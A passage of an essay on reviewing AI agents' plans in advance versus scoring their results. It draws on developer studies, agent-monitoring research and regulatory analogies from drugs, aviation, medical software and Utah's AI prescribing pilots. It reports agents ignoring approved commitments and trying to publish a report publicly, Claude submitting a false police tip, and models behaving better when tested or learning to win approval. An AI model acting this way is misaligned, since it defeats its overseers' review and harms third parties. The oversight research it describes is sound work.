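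Approving a plan permits one piece of work and does not change the agent. But companies also train models on human feedback, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns of a feedback loop in which training reinforces poor oversight.

### How developers read plans

For *Waypoint*, researchers at the Technical University of Munich interviewed ten people who write software with agents. Six skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or approved them with little review. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work later or expected to check the code. One person read at most a page of any plan, and once lost 30 minutes during a deployment because of a section they had skipped. Another had answered so many requests for confirmation that they had learned to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

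*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. Mitchell and colleagues cite its finding that developers treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. One interviewee barely looked at the finished code because they had already seen the plan. Another spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line. Either habit may be reasonable alone, but a developer who skims the plan because she will check the code, and then skims the code because she approved the plan, has not checked either one carefully.

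Careful reading would not have exposed every fault. One of the ten interviewees described a plan that a network restriction made impossible. Another team had recorded the restriction deep in its wiki, but the agent had not found it, so the plan did not mention it. Similarly, a plan to drop two valve suppliers could omit the finances of the remaining ones.

### How often people approve

*Waypoint* cites an approval rate of 82 per cent for HULA, an agent deployed at the software company Atlassian that needs an engineer to approve its plan before it writes code. The figure comes from *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents*, a 2025 conference paper by Wannita Takerngsaksiri and colleagues. It excludes tasks for which HULA failed to generate a plan, and it does not show whether the plans that engineers turned down were worse than the ones they approved.

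Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives more recent figures for Claude Code, which could ask users to approve individual commands as well as plans. Users approved 97 per cent of the command requests but rejected 39 per cent of plans. The high approval rate for commands is partly to be expected, because most commands are routine. The rejections suggest that people do think about plans, although some users may only have wanted a small revision. HULA's plans were approved at a higher rate, but the products and their users differ, so the comparison does not show that developers have become stricter since.

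Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. To measure it, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment did much better, but judging actions was their only task.

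Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action before the agent takes it. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053, including 800 that a person had approved. People blocked only six that the classifier let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point over the classifier alone.

These figures call for some caution because they support a product change that Anthropic wanted to make, and because the testers were not protecting their own work. Evidence from real use shows the same pattern but is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode included a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two sets of sessions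 may have involved different work. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to systems in use.

Auto mode is also a form of advance review, in which an AI system reviews a single action rather than a longer plan. It works best when the danger is visible in the action, such as a command that deletes a database. The studies of permission requests therefore provide little evidence about whether a person can judge a longer plan, which may be harmful only because of how its parts fit together.

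### The Waypoint experiment

The Munich researchers built a tool, also called Waypoint, to make plans easier to review. It requires the agent to list its assumptions and the evidence for each, explain important decisions and the alternatives it rejected, and state what it could not inspect. Every phase of the plan ends with criteria for deciding whether the phase is complete. The developer can comment on any passage, reject an assumption or add a criterion, and the tool keeps each version of the plan.

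Sixteen developers each planned one feature with Waypoint and another with an ordinary plan mode. Both features were for Karakeep, an open-source program for saving bookmarks that none of the developers knew. One was a way to recover deleted bookmarks, and the other was a way to put bookmarks in a chosen order. Half the developers worked with Claude Code and half with Codex, and the researchers varied the order of the tools and tasks. Developers revised each plan until they believed an agent could carry it out reliably without help. They then rated the experience and answered three questions from memory. Afterwards, the researchers had agents carry out all 32 plans unsupervised.

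| Measure | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing and revising the plan | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Separate requests, questions and comments | 54 | 83 |
| Those asking for tests or other evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Willingness to let the agent carry out the plan, from 1 to 5 | 3.38 | 3.88 |
| Developers' commitments that the agent followed | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |

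The times include waiting for the agent to revise the plan. Developers asked for 21 rounds of revision with each tool, so extra rounds did not cause the longer reviews. They made more requests about what the software should do and how to test it, and fewer about the layout of the plan. Some developers still reviewed very little. In seven of the 32 sessions, the developer made no request or comment that the researchers could classify.

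The last row covers requests about the software's behaviour, construction or testing that made it into the accepted plan. Six of the seven that agents ignored after ordinary planning concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in stages. For example, one developer asked the agent to compare its finished work with every requirement in the original request. The accepted plan included this check, but the agent never did it. Another developer's plan called for one shared route to the data, to avoid changing 83 places in the program separately. The agent built the route, used it in one place and added separate filters elsewhere, across 34 files.

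Waypoint's better record may be due as much to what happened after approval as to the review. It instructed the agent to check each criterion while it worked and attach evidence. The ordinary workflows did not include that system, and the developers' requests differed too. The 51 commitments came from only 13 people, so one person's habits or one badly executed plan could affect several of them.

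All 32 programs passed every test the researchers had written for the requested features, and so did 16 more that agents wrote without any plan. One of the 32 included the server work but not the planned changes to the website and mobile app, and it failed a basic check of the code's consistency. Someone who scored only the test results would have called it complete. The approved plan had not prevented the failure, but it gave the researchers a list of parts to check for afterwards.

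### Greater willingness without better quiz scores

Developers were significantly more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan, and said they trusted the tool more. But their scores on the three questions did not differ significantly between the tools, and neither did the ratings they gave after each task of how well they understood what the plan would change and why. When they had to choose between the tools, however, 15 of the 16 said Waypoint had given them a better understanding.

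One explanation is that a well-organised plan made them feel informed without teaching them much. This is plausible because people in He and colleagues' study trusted flawed plans as often as good ones. If it is right, a better review screen could make oversight worse by encouraging people to approve plans they would otherwise have questioned.

The questions may also have missed a good reason for the developers' confidence. Two of the three were about how the existing program worked, and only one was about the plan. A developer who has added a test for every requirement can reasonably be more willing to proceed, even if she remembers no more about the program. The operations director might approve a new ordering formula that she cannot explain, provided the plan stops if a supplier's credit rating falls. The researchers call this "justified delegation", meaning approval based on a plan's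 stated terms and evidence rather than on general trust in the agent.

That justification depends on somebody checking the terms. Waypoint's 16 plans contained 210 criteria. Agents marked 161 as complete and attached evidence, but these records were the agents' own accounts of their work. The other 49 needed a person's judgement, and nobody evaluated them because the agents were working alone.

The experiment does not show which explanation is right. With 16 people and three questions, it could have missed a moderate improvement in understanding. Because every plan led to a program that passed the tests, it also did not show whether Waypoint helps people refuse a bad plan. A direct test would give developers both sound and faulty plans and see whether their willingness rose only for the sound ones.

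### What agents do after approval

An agent may have to improvise when part of a plan fails. In one case at Anthropic, Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do. Someone who had approved a plan to use the internal drive would have had no reason to expect the report to go to a public site.

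Some agents depart from their instructions without such an obstacle. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 attempts to repair real software, though *Waypoint* cites the study with a count of 16,991. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the fault, repair it and then test the repair. Some attempts used this plan, and others used a changed version of it or none at all. The researchers scored how closely each attempt followed its plan:

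> compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of the plan's phases that the agent performed, and order is the share that it began in the right sequence. Fidelity falls if the agent adds other kinds of work. An agent that finds and repairs the code, but doesn't reproduce the fault or test the repair, gets 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, for an overall score of 0.63. An agent that completes all four phases and also runs the project's existing tests gets 0.8 for fidelity and 0.93 overall, although the extra tests are useful. The score therefore measures how far an agent departed from the plan, but not whether the departure did harm.

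The four models departed from the plan in different ways. Devstral-small usually followed the phases in order but added others. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing easier faults and followed the plan more closely on harder ones. The two DeepSeek models frequently left phases out or changed their order. Training seems to explain part of this, because the models carried out much of the standard procedure even without a plan. When Liu and colleagues moved the repair ahead of reproducing the fault, Devstral-small still tended to reproduce the fault first.

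Agents followed plans imperfectly, but every model still repaired fewer programs without one. Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate, probably because agents pay less attention to early instructions as the record of their work grows. But some agents succeeded only when they had no plan. With the standard plan, they wrote a faulty test to reproduce the problem and then kept trying to satisfy it.

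Nobody had approved these plans individually, and the four models are well behind the best current ones, so the study cannot show how often today's agents depart from a plan that a user has accepted. But it does show why that rate depends on what counts as a departure. *Waypoint*'s researchers compared the finished work with what the developer had requested. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) instead judges an agent that openly revises its plan against the revised version. This fairly tests whether agents do what they have announced, but an agent could get a perfect score for following a plan that its user never saw. The director would need a rule that any important change to the approved plan must be sent back to her for review.

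### Finding the decisions that need checking

If a long record of work contains many harmless departures, the overseer needs help to find the few that matter. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested AI monitors on this in three ways:

- They deleted requirements from the description of a software project. The monitor had to notice which important behaviours in the finished program the remaining text did not call for.
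- They changed five documented behaviours in a program in ways that its existing tests did not detect. The monitor had to find the changes.
- They took 100 real sessions with coding agents and cut each one off just before the user's feedback. The monitor had to identify the decision that needed the user's attention, and the evidence for it.

In an example of the second kind, a scoring program should accept only exact matches, but the altered version accepts answers with a similar meaning. The program still runs and passes its tests, but its scores no longer mean the same thing. In an example of the third kind, an agent cleaning up after a session deletes saved data that the user may have wanted to keep.

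Sun and colleagues also developed a method that groups each request with the agent's actions and reported results, and links everything to the original record, so that the monitor does not have to search one long log. This improved most scores across eight models, but no model scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures used for the real sessions. Those sessions also contain only problems that a user noticed and mentioned, so a monitor that found all of them might still miss problems that users overlook.

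A monitor of this kind reads what the agent actually did, so it can catch actions that were never in the plan. But it may catch them too late to prevent damage such as deleted data, unless the agent pauses for a check before each step that cannot be undone.

### The false police tip

Sometimes nobody looks at the record for months. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked the model to invent example tasks for random web pages and carry them out. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

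Ava Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) relays a report that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after Claude sent it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, which was 81 days after Claude sent the tip. Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) two days later. It names none of the organisations affected, but one of its four categories of behaviour is submitting a sensitive form on a real website when Claude should not have. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world effects.

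Someone reviewing the overall plan might well have missed the danger. The plan was to invent and perform tasks on random pages, so the reviewer could not have seen a police website listed in it. To catch the danger, the reviewer would have had to ask what Claude would do on a page where submitting a form could cause harm.

A reviewer who saw this task beforehand could easily have caught the problem. Claude was about to give the police false information about a murder, and anyone who read that proposal would have seen what was wrong without expert knowledge or a long forecast. But if Claude was working through many pages, a person approving each task might have been pressing "yes" by habit when this one appeared. It would have been more practical to check every form automatically before submission, or to let Claude practise only on copies of web pages.

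Scoring the results might have made matters worse. If the score had counted completed tasks, a submitted form would have looked like good work, and training on that score would have encouraged Claude to submit more forms like it.

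## Regulators that require approval in advance

Governments had to choose between judging plans and judging results long before AI systems existed. A state can make a factory submit its boiler for inspection before lighting it, which is a form of advance review. Alternatively, it can make the factory liable, so that anyone the boiler injures can sue for damages. Liability is closer to outcome scoring, because the prospect of paying is supposed to make the factory careful without any official having to understand the boiler.

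### Rules before an accident or damages afterwards

The economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations that decide which method works better.

| Consideration | Favours liability afterwards | Favours rules in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk | The firm | The regulator |
| Whether the firm could pay for the harm | It could pay in full | The harm could exceed everything it owns |
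| Whether victims would sue | They can easily trace the harm to the firm | The harm is slow, widely spread or hard to trace |
| Cost of running the system | Accidents are rare, so there are few cases | Checking is cheap compared with going to court |

A firm usually knows its machinery better than an official does. If it has to pay for all the harm it causes, it will choose sensible precautions without anyone outside the firm needing to understand them. But a firm with £1 million in assets faces the same penalty for destroying a street as for destroying a city. And someone who falls ill 20 years after breathing a chemical may never find out which factory released it.

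These considerations conflict when an overseer cannot fully understand an AI system's plans. The system has more information about the supply chain than the operations director does, which favours judging it by results. However, the system owns nothing, and giving it a low score does not compensate a supplier it has bankrupted. If the supplier fails in November, the July score cannot reflect that harm, just as a court does not hear a case about an injury that nobody traces to its cause.

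Two formulas express the problem with liability. Let x be what a firm spends on precautions, p(x) the chance of an accident, h the harm an accident would do, q the chance that the victims sue, and y the value of everything the firm owns.

> cost to society = x + p(x)·h
>
> cost to the firm under liability = x + q·p(x)·(h or y, whichever is smaller)

A firm that might not be sued for the harm it causes (q below 1), or whose assets are too small to pay for it (y below h), counts only part of that harm and may spend too little on precautions. A regulator can count all of it, but does not know h for every firm and has to set one rule for firms that differ. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell concludes that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is generally best.

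An invented example shows why. Basic precautions cost £10,000 and reduce the chance of an accident from 10 to 4 per cent, while full precautions cost £40,000 and reduce it to 2 per cent. An accident at firm A would cause £500,000 of harm, but the firm has only £50,000 in assets. An accident at firm B would cause £3 million of harm, which the firm could pay for. Every victim sues, and the regulator cannot tell the two firms apart.

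| Policy | Firm A: precautions and cost to society | Firm B: precautions and cost to society | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability only | None, £50,000 | Full, £100,000 | £150,000 |
| Full precautions required, no liability | Full, £50,000 | Full, £100,000 | £150,000 |
| Basic precautions required, no liability | Basic, £30,000 | Basic, £130,000 | £160,000 |
| Basic precautions required, with liability | Basic, £30,000 | Full, £100,000 | £130,000 |

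The rule makes firm A take precautions it would otherwise skip, and liability makes firm B take more than the rule requires. A regulator who had only the rule would require full precautions, which are wasteful for firm A, but with liability in place she can require less.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, also recommend a lower standard when both methods apply, but for a different reason. They study negligence, under which a firm pays only if a court decides it was careless. A firm that cannot tell how much care a court will later demand may take too little, and a minimum standard corrects this. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) accept the conclusion but show the proof needs a further assumption. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* also supports using both methods when the harm is death or serious injury, for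 which no payment fully compensates the victim.

### Drug approval as a series of small bets

Drug regulation is the best-known system of approval in advance. In the United States it works roughly like this:

1. A company tests a compound in the laboratory and in animals, then sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for the first trial in people. The FDA has 30 days to stop it.
2. The company gives the drug to between 20 and 100 people, usually starting with very low doses, to see how much they tolerate.
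3. It tries the drug on up to several hundred patients to find a suitable dose and early signs of benefit.
4. It tests the drug on a larger group, often between 300 and 3,000 patients, and usually compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment. It states in advance which result will count as success.
5. It applies to sell the drug, and the FDA reviews the results of the trials.
6. Doctors prescribe the drug while the FDA collects reports of harm. The agency can add warnings, demand further studies or have the drug withdrawn.

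At each stage of drug testing, an FDA reviewer judges a plan to expose a limited number of people, and the results become evidence for the next decision. The reviewer therefore doesn't have to predict from a chemical formula what a drug will do to a million people. This process combines advance review with outcome scoring on a small scale. Early on, the reviewer's main task is to make sure that the next step is small enough that a mistake would be bearable. The London trial of TGN1412 failed at this because researchers dosed the volunteers only minutes apart.

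A reviewer who can demand evidence can block a dangerous product without knowing what the danger is. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the FDA, repeatedly rejected the safety evidence as inadequate and later asked about reports of nerve damage. She did not know that the drug harmed unborn children, which doctors in Germany and Australia discovered while she waited for better answers. The drug harmed some 10,000 children worldwide but very few in the United States, where the company had only given out samples for testing.

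### Problems found after approval

Even a large trial can miss a rare side effect. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has a 74 per cent chance of including no such case. Once a million people take the drug, it will seriously harm about 100 of them. Trials also tend to exclude people who are frail or take several other medicines, and most end long before a slowly developing harm could appear.

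Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Of these, 71 (32 per cent) later received a prominent "boxed" warning, were the subject of an FDA safety announcement, or were withdrawn for safety reasons. For half of those 71, the first such event came more than four years after approval. Only three drugs were withdrawn, so most of these discoveries changed how doctors used a drug without showing that the approval had been wrong.

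Such figures depend heavily on what counts as a safety problem. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an older estimate that a drug has a 20 per cent chance of getting a boxed warning or being withdrawn within 25 years. That estimate leaves out safety announcements. By contrast, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* counts every new warning added to a label. It covers 52 cancer drugs approved by a faster route that relies on early signs of benefit, and finds that 36 had a later safety action. Six of the 52 got a boxed warning and two were withdrawn for safety reasons.

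The FDA often approves a drug on condition that the company keeps studying it. According to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*, 97 of the 110 new products approved between 2009 and 2012 came with at least one required study. But many of these were not new studies in patients. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* finds that 37 of the same 110 products had no required or promised new clinical study. The FDA tends to have less leverage after approval because the company already has the approval it wanted.

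### What the delay costs

Journalists and courts can identify the people harmed by a bad drug, but people who die waiting for a good drug that arrives two years late look like ordinary victims of their disease. Reviewers therefore have a reason to be too cautious, and a count of safety problems would not show whether they are.

A change in American law offers some evidence of how much slow approval harms patients. In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return set deadlines for reviews. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster reviews gave patients the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 extra years of life. They estimated that the harm from faster reviews was no more than about 56,000 years of life, an extreme upper limit based on drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew.

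This is stronger evidence for faster review than for less review, because the FDA gained staff at the same time. Downing and colleagues likewise found fewer later safety problems among drugs that the FDA had reviewed in under 200 days, perhaps because the evidence for them was clearer. Drugs approved just before a deadline had more problems than others. The FDA's review is also only a small part of the wait, since the trials before it commonly take six years or more. AI could help reviewers read an application much faster, but side effects that develop slowly would still take just as long to appear.

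### The Boeing 737 MAX

Drug reviewers can examine trial results, though companies run most of the trials. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) depended even more on the applicant when it reviewed the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that later crashed twice within five months, killing 346 people. The FAA approved it as an amendment to an existing design. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020) dates the approval to 8 March 2017 and describes the aircraft as the 12th variant of the 737.

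Software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without any action by the pilots, helped cause both crashes. Boeing added it so that the new aircraft would feel the same to fly as the earlier 737s (Fortune, 2020), which would let airlines avoid expensive new training. In each crash, a single faulty sensor triggered the software, which pushed the nose down repeatedly.

The FAA does not have enough specialists to check everything itself, and American law lets it delegate much of the work to manufacturers' employees, who act on the agency's behalf while remaining on the company's payroll. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated to Boeing 79 of the 91 plans for showing that the 737 MAX met the rules. Boeing had presented the flight-control software MCAS as a modest extension of an existing system, so FAA engineers did not give it special attention.

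That view fit the first version better than the final one. The first version worked only at high speed, needed two different kinds of signal before it acted, and could move the horizontal part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could move the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time in response to one sensor. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing had not sent certification documents detailing the change to the FAA. The agency's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not, so the FAA assessed a weaker system than the one it allowed to fly.

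Some of the missing information was about how pilots would react. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and respond within about four seconds. According to Fortune, a Boeing test pilot in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds and concluded that the result could have been catastrophic. In a report quoted by Good Morning America, the House committee accused Boeing of failing to classify MCAS as safety-critical and of playing down its novelty to avoid scrutiny and extra training. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. A jury acquitted one of them the following year.

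The committee also blamed the regulator. Its announcement of the report, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), refers to "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The majority party's staff wrote the report, and the head of the FAA had earlier denied that the system was broken. But the inspector general's account of the missing documents does not depend on the committee's view of who was most to blame.

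The operations director could make the same mistake without anyone lying to her. Suppose she approves an ordering formula that can change a weekly order by at most 5 per cent, and in testing the AI system finds that it needs to allow changes of 20 per cent. If it treats this as a detail and goes ahead, it will be using a plan she didn't approve. Requiring the system to bring important changes back to her would help only if someone else checked whether it had made any.

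Seeing the results did not get the error corrected in time either. After the first crash, in October 2018, the FAA estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, and a second MAX crashed in March 2019.

### Approving future changes to medical software

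Requiring a new approval for every change slows improvements to software. The FDA had this problem with medical devices that use AI, because developers can retrain a model whenever they get more data. Since the end of 2022, US law has let a manufacturer ask for approval of certain future changes along with the device itself, by submitting what the FDA calls a predetermined change control plan.

The plan's three parts describe the changes that the manufacturer may make, set out how it will develop and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks. For example, a company that sells software for spotting strokes on brain scans might ask to retrain it for new types of scanner. The plan could require the new version to find at least 92 per cent of the strokes in a set of scans that the developers had never used. If a version passes, the company can release it without returning to the FDA. The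 earlier approval does not cover a version that fails or one that also looks for tumours.

So the FDA reviews a rule for accepting changes, and each change is then judged by its test results. This suits an overseer who cannot understand how a retrained model works, as long as the test measures what matters and the manufacturer cannot exploit it. The manufacturer could, for example, keep testing new versions until one passes. If each of 20 inadequate versions has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass. The plan therefore has to set a passing score and limit how often the manufacturer can test on the same scans.

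### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah has gone further by letting AI systems make some medical decisions. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company and one product for a limited time, if the agency that regulates the field agrees. In October 2026 the state began a pilot in which software from a company called Nolla Health prescribes creams and other topical treatments for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

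| Stage | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it |
| Next stage, covering 500 patients | Reviews prescriptions every day, after the AI has issued them |
| Final stage | Reviews a sample every week |

The pilot moves from reviewing prescriptions in advance to checking them afterwards as evidence accumulates. It also limits the harm from a mistake, because the software can choose only from treatments approved beforehand, cannot prescribe pills, and does not treat severe acne. A physician who finds a wrong prescription the next day can usually still correct it, unlike a mistaken operation.

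A hundred patients are enough to reveal a common fault but may not reveal a rare one. If the software makes a serious mistake in one case out of 200, there is a 61 per cent chance that the physician will see no such mistake in the first 100 cases. The later checks therefore have to look for faults that the first stage missed, as well as confirm what it found.

Evidence about one kind of decision may be of little use in judging another, as Utah discovered in an earlier pilot with Doctronic, a company that uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Originally, the system could renew prescriptions without advance approval once physicians had checked 250 in total. Each group of medicines now needs 250 checks of its own, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Under the old rule, 240 renewals of blood pressure tablets and ten of antidepressants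 would have been enough to end advance approval for both.

The early results from Doctronic also depend on how agreement is counted. Human Progress quotes figures from the first review, in which the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and at least one of two physicians agreed with 97 per cent of those recommendations. If the physicians had judged independently, each would have needed to agree only about 83 per cent of the time to reach that figure. When the AI instead passed a case to a physician, the physicians judged this too cautious in 31 per cent of their reviews. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the company's own physicians supplied the data, although the state has begun an independent review.

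Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its system's recommendations. This figure measures whether the system prescribes what a clinician would have prescribed, not whether patients' skin improved, so it is a form of approval given before the results are known. Doctors understand mild acne well, so their agreement is a reasonable guide to whether a treatment for it will work. Their agreement would be a worse guide if a system had found a better treatment than doctors know of.

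Utah combines these checks with liability. The overseeing physician remains the prescriber of record, patients can still sue, and the company must either carry insurance for harm caused by the AI or be able to pay for that harm itself. According to TechTarget, the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello complained that Doctronic's contract was unclear about the company's accountability for injuries. The state's medical board has also raised concerns about supervision. The Nolla system may also need the FDA's approval as a medical device, since a state can relax only its own rules.

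### Permission to train an AI model

Doctors already know a good deal about acne treatments, but regulators asked to approve the training of a new AI model would have much less to rely on, because nobody would yet have seen its abilities. In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for governments to have the power to stop or discourage companies from releasing a model that carries a serious danger of catastrophe. In November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, extended the idea to work inside AI companies.

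Lifland (2026) quotes the main proposals in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. The government could block a release, an internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions.

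Amodei also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. The wait would apply without the regulator having to decide whether the model was safe, and it would give evaluators time to watch how the model behaved. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic is voluntarily adopting a 14-day version.

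The proposal would also keep liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that compliance with AI law should not protect a company from being sued, and that lawsuits alone would not ensure safety. Shavell's model supports this combination of regulation and liability. The combination matters more for AI than for a boiler, because an AI catastrophe could do far more damage than any company could pay for.

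Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, supports the power to block training but expects the judgements to be disputed, because nobody yet has a reliable way to assess the risk. The group's model predicts that even a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, though this estimate is very uncertain. Lifland would prefer a longer wait and an international agreement to slow down.

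In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) criticises schemes that require a company to convince auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Westover argues that nobody knows how to make a sound case of this kind for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while under strong pressure to say yes, so companies might carry on as before, but with the auditors' approval. Westover favours alternatives that do not require anyone to decide whether a particular model is safe, such as a cap on the computing power used for AI research. These would also slow down harmless work, and Westover accepts that a slowdown has drawbacks.

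The 737 MAX case supports part of this criticism. The FAA had detailed rules and decades of experience with aircraft, and it still approved a dangerous system because it relied on Boeing's account. Evaluators inside AI companies could reduce regulators' dependence on a company's account if they are free to look at what the company has not chosen to show them, but they would not supply the missing science.

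### Where the comparison with drugs fails

A drug behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested, although drug companies do adapt to their reviewers by choosing which compounds to submit and which measures to report. An AI model, by contrast, may recognise a test and behave better during it than in use. If developers also train models on reviewers' verdicts, each new model may become better at obtaining approval, including in ways that have nothing to do with safety. The FDA makes too few decisions, too slowly, to shape molecules in this way.

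Small trials also limit harm less reliably for AI than for drugs. One patient's reaction to a drug does not spread to the others, so a trial with 50 patients usually puts only 50 people at risk. But a capable model with internet access could copy itself or attack other systems during its first test. Testing it on fewer users would not be enough, so the developer would have to restrict what the model can access.

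Drug trials can also detect harm that affects only some patients, because each patient provides partly independent evidence. A thousand copies of one AI model share the same faults, so they might all work well in ordinary conditions and then fail together in a rare event. A regulator who counted them as a thousand separate successes would greatly overestimate the model's safety.

An AI developer can run the same model a million times in a simulation, restore it to its earlier state after every test, and examine its internal workings while it operates, which no drug company can do with a patient. A regulator could therefore require far more testing before approval than the FDA does, at much less risk to people, but the tests would cover only the dangers that the simulation includes.

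## Research funding and publishing: judging proposals or results

A new drug needs approval in advance, so nobody can compare it with similar drugs that companies sold without approval. Scientific publishing allows that comparison. Most journals decide whether to publish a study after they have seen its results, but over 300 also accept some studies on the plan alone, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*. The journal *Cortex* launched this format, the Registered Report, in 2013. It works like this:

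1. The researchers send the journal their question, hypotheses, methods and planned analyses before they collect any data.
2. Reviewers criticise the plan while the researchers can still change it. If the editor thinks the study would answer a worthwhile question, the journal gives it "in-principle acceptance", which is a promise to publish the article whatever the results.
3. The researchers carry out the plan. *Ten simple rules for writing a Registered Report* advises them to ask the editor before any substantial change, such as a different analysis or group of participants.
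4. They submit the finished article. Reviewers check that they followed the plan and that the conclusions fit the evidence, but may not reject the article because of its results or reopen the argument about its methods. The researchers can add analyses they thought of later if they label them as such.

In-principle acceptance is much like foresight approval in MONA. Researchers earn their reward, a publication, for a plan that reviewers judged useful before seeing the results. They can lose it by abandoning the plan, but a more exciting result earns them nothing extra from the journal.

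### How selecting on results distorts research

Editors of ordinary journals judge studies by their results. They tend to prefer positive results, meaning those that support the researchers' hypothesis, and researchers who expect a rejection may never write up negative ones. This is called publication bias. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98 per cent of positive antidepressant trials are published, compared with 48 per cent of negative ones. If 50 of 100 trials were positive, doctors would read about 49 successes and 24 failures, and would think the drugs worked in about two-thirds of trials instead of half.

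Selection also changes how researchers analyse their data. A researcher can try different outcome measures or exclude different patients until a test indicates an effect, or stop collecting data as soon as one does, much as a manufacturer can keep testing new versions of its software until one passes. At the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, five independent tests of a treatment that does nothing have a 23 per cent chance of producing at least one apparent success. The researcher may sincerely believe that the analysis that produced it was the right choice all along.

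Comparing published reports with the plans researchers filed in advance can reveal what the researchers left out. *A manifesto for reproducible science* describes one such comparison for psychology experiments. About 70 per cent of the reports omitted at least one outcome that the researchers had measured, and the omitted outcomes were much more likely to be negative.

A version of this problem occurs in machine learning when researchers compare their method with a weak competitor. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a review of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. Researchers claimed to beat standard methods in 93 per cent of the articles, but 79 per cent of those claims relied on a comparison with a weak standard method.

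### Positive results in Registered Reports

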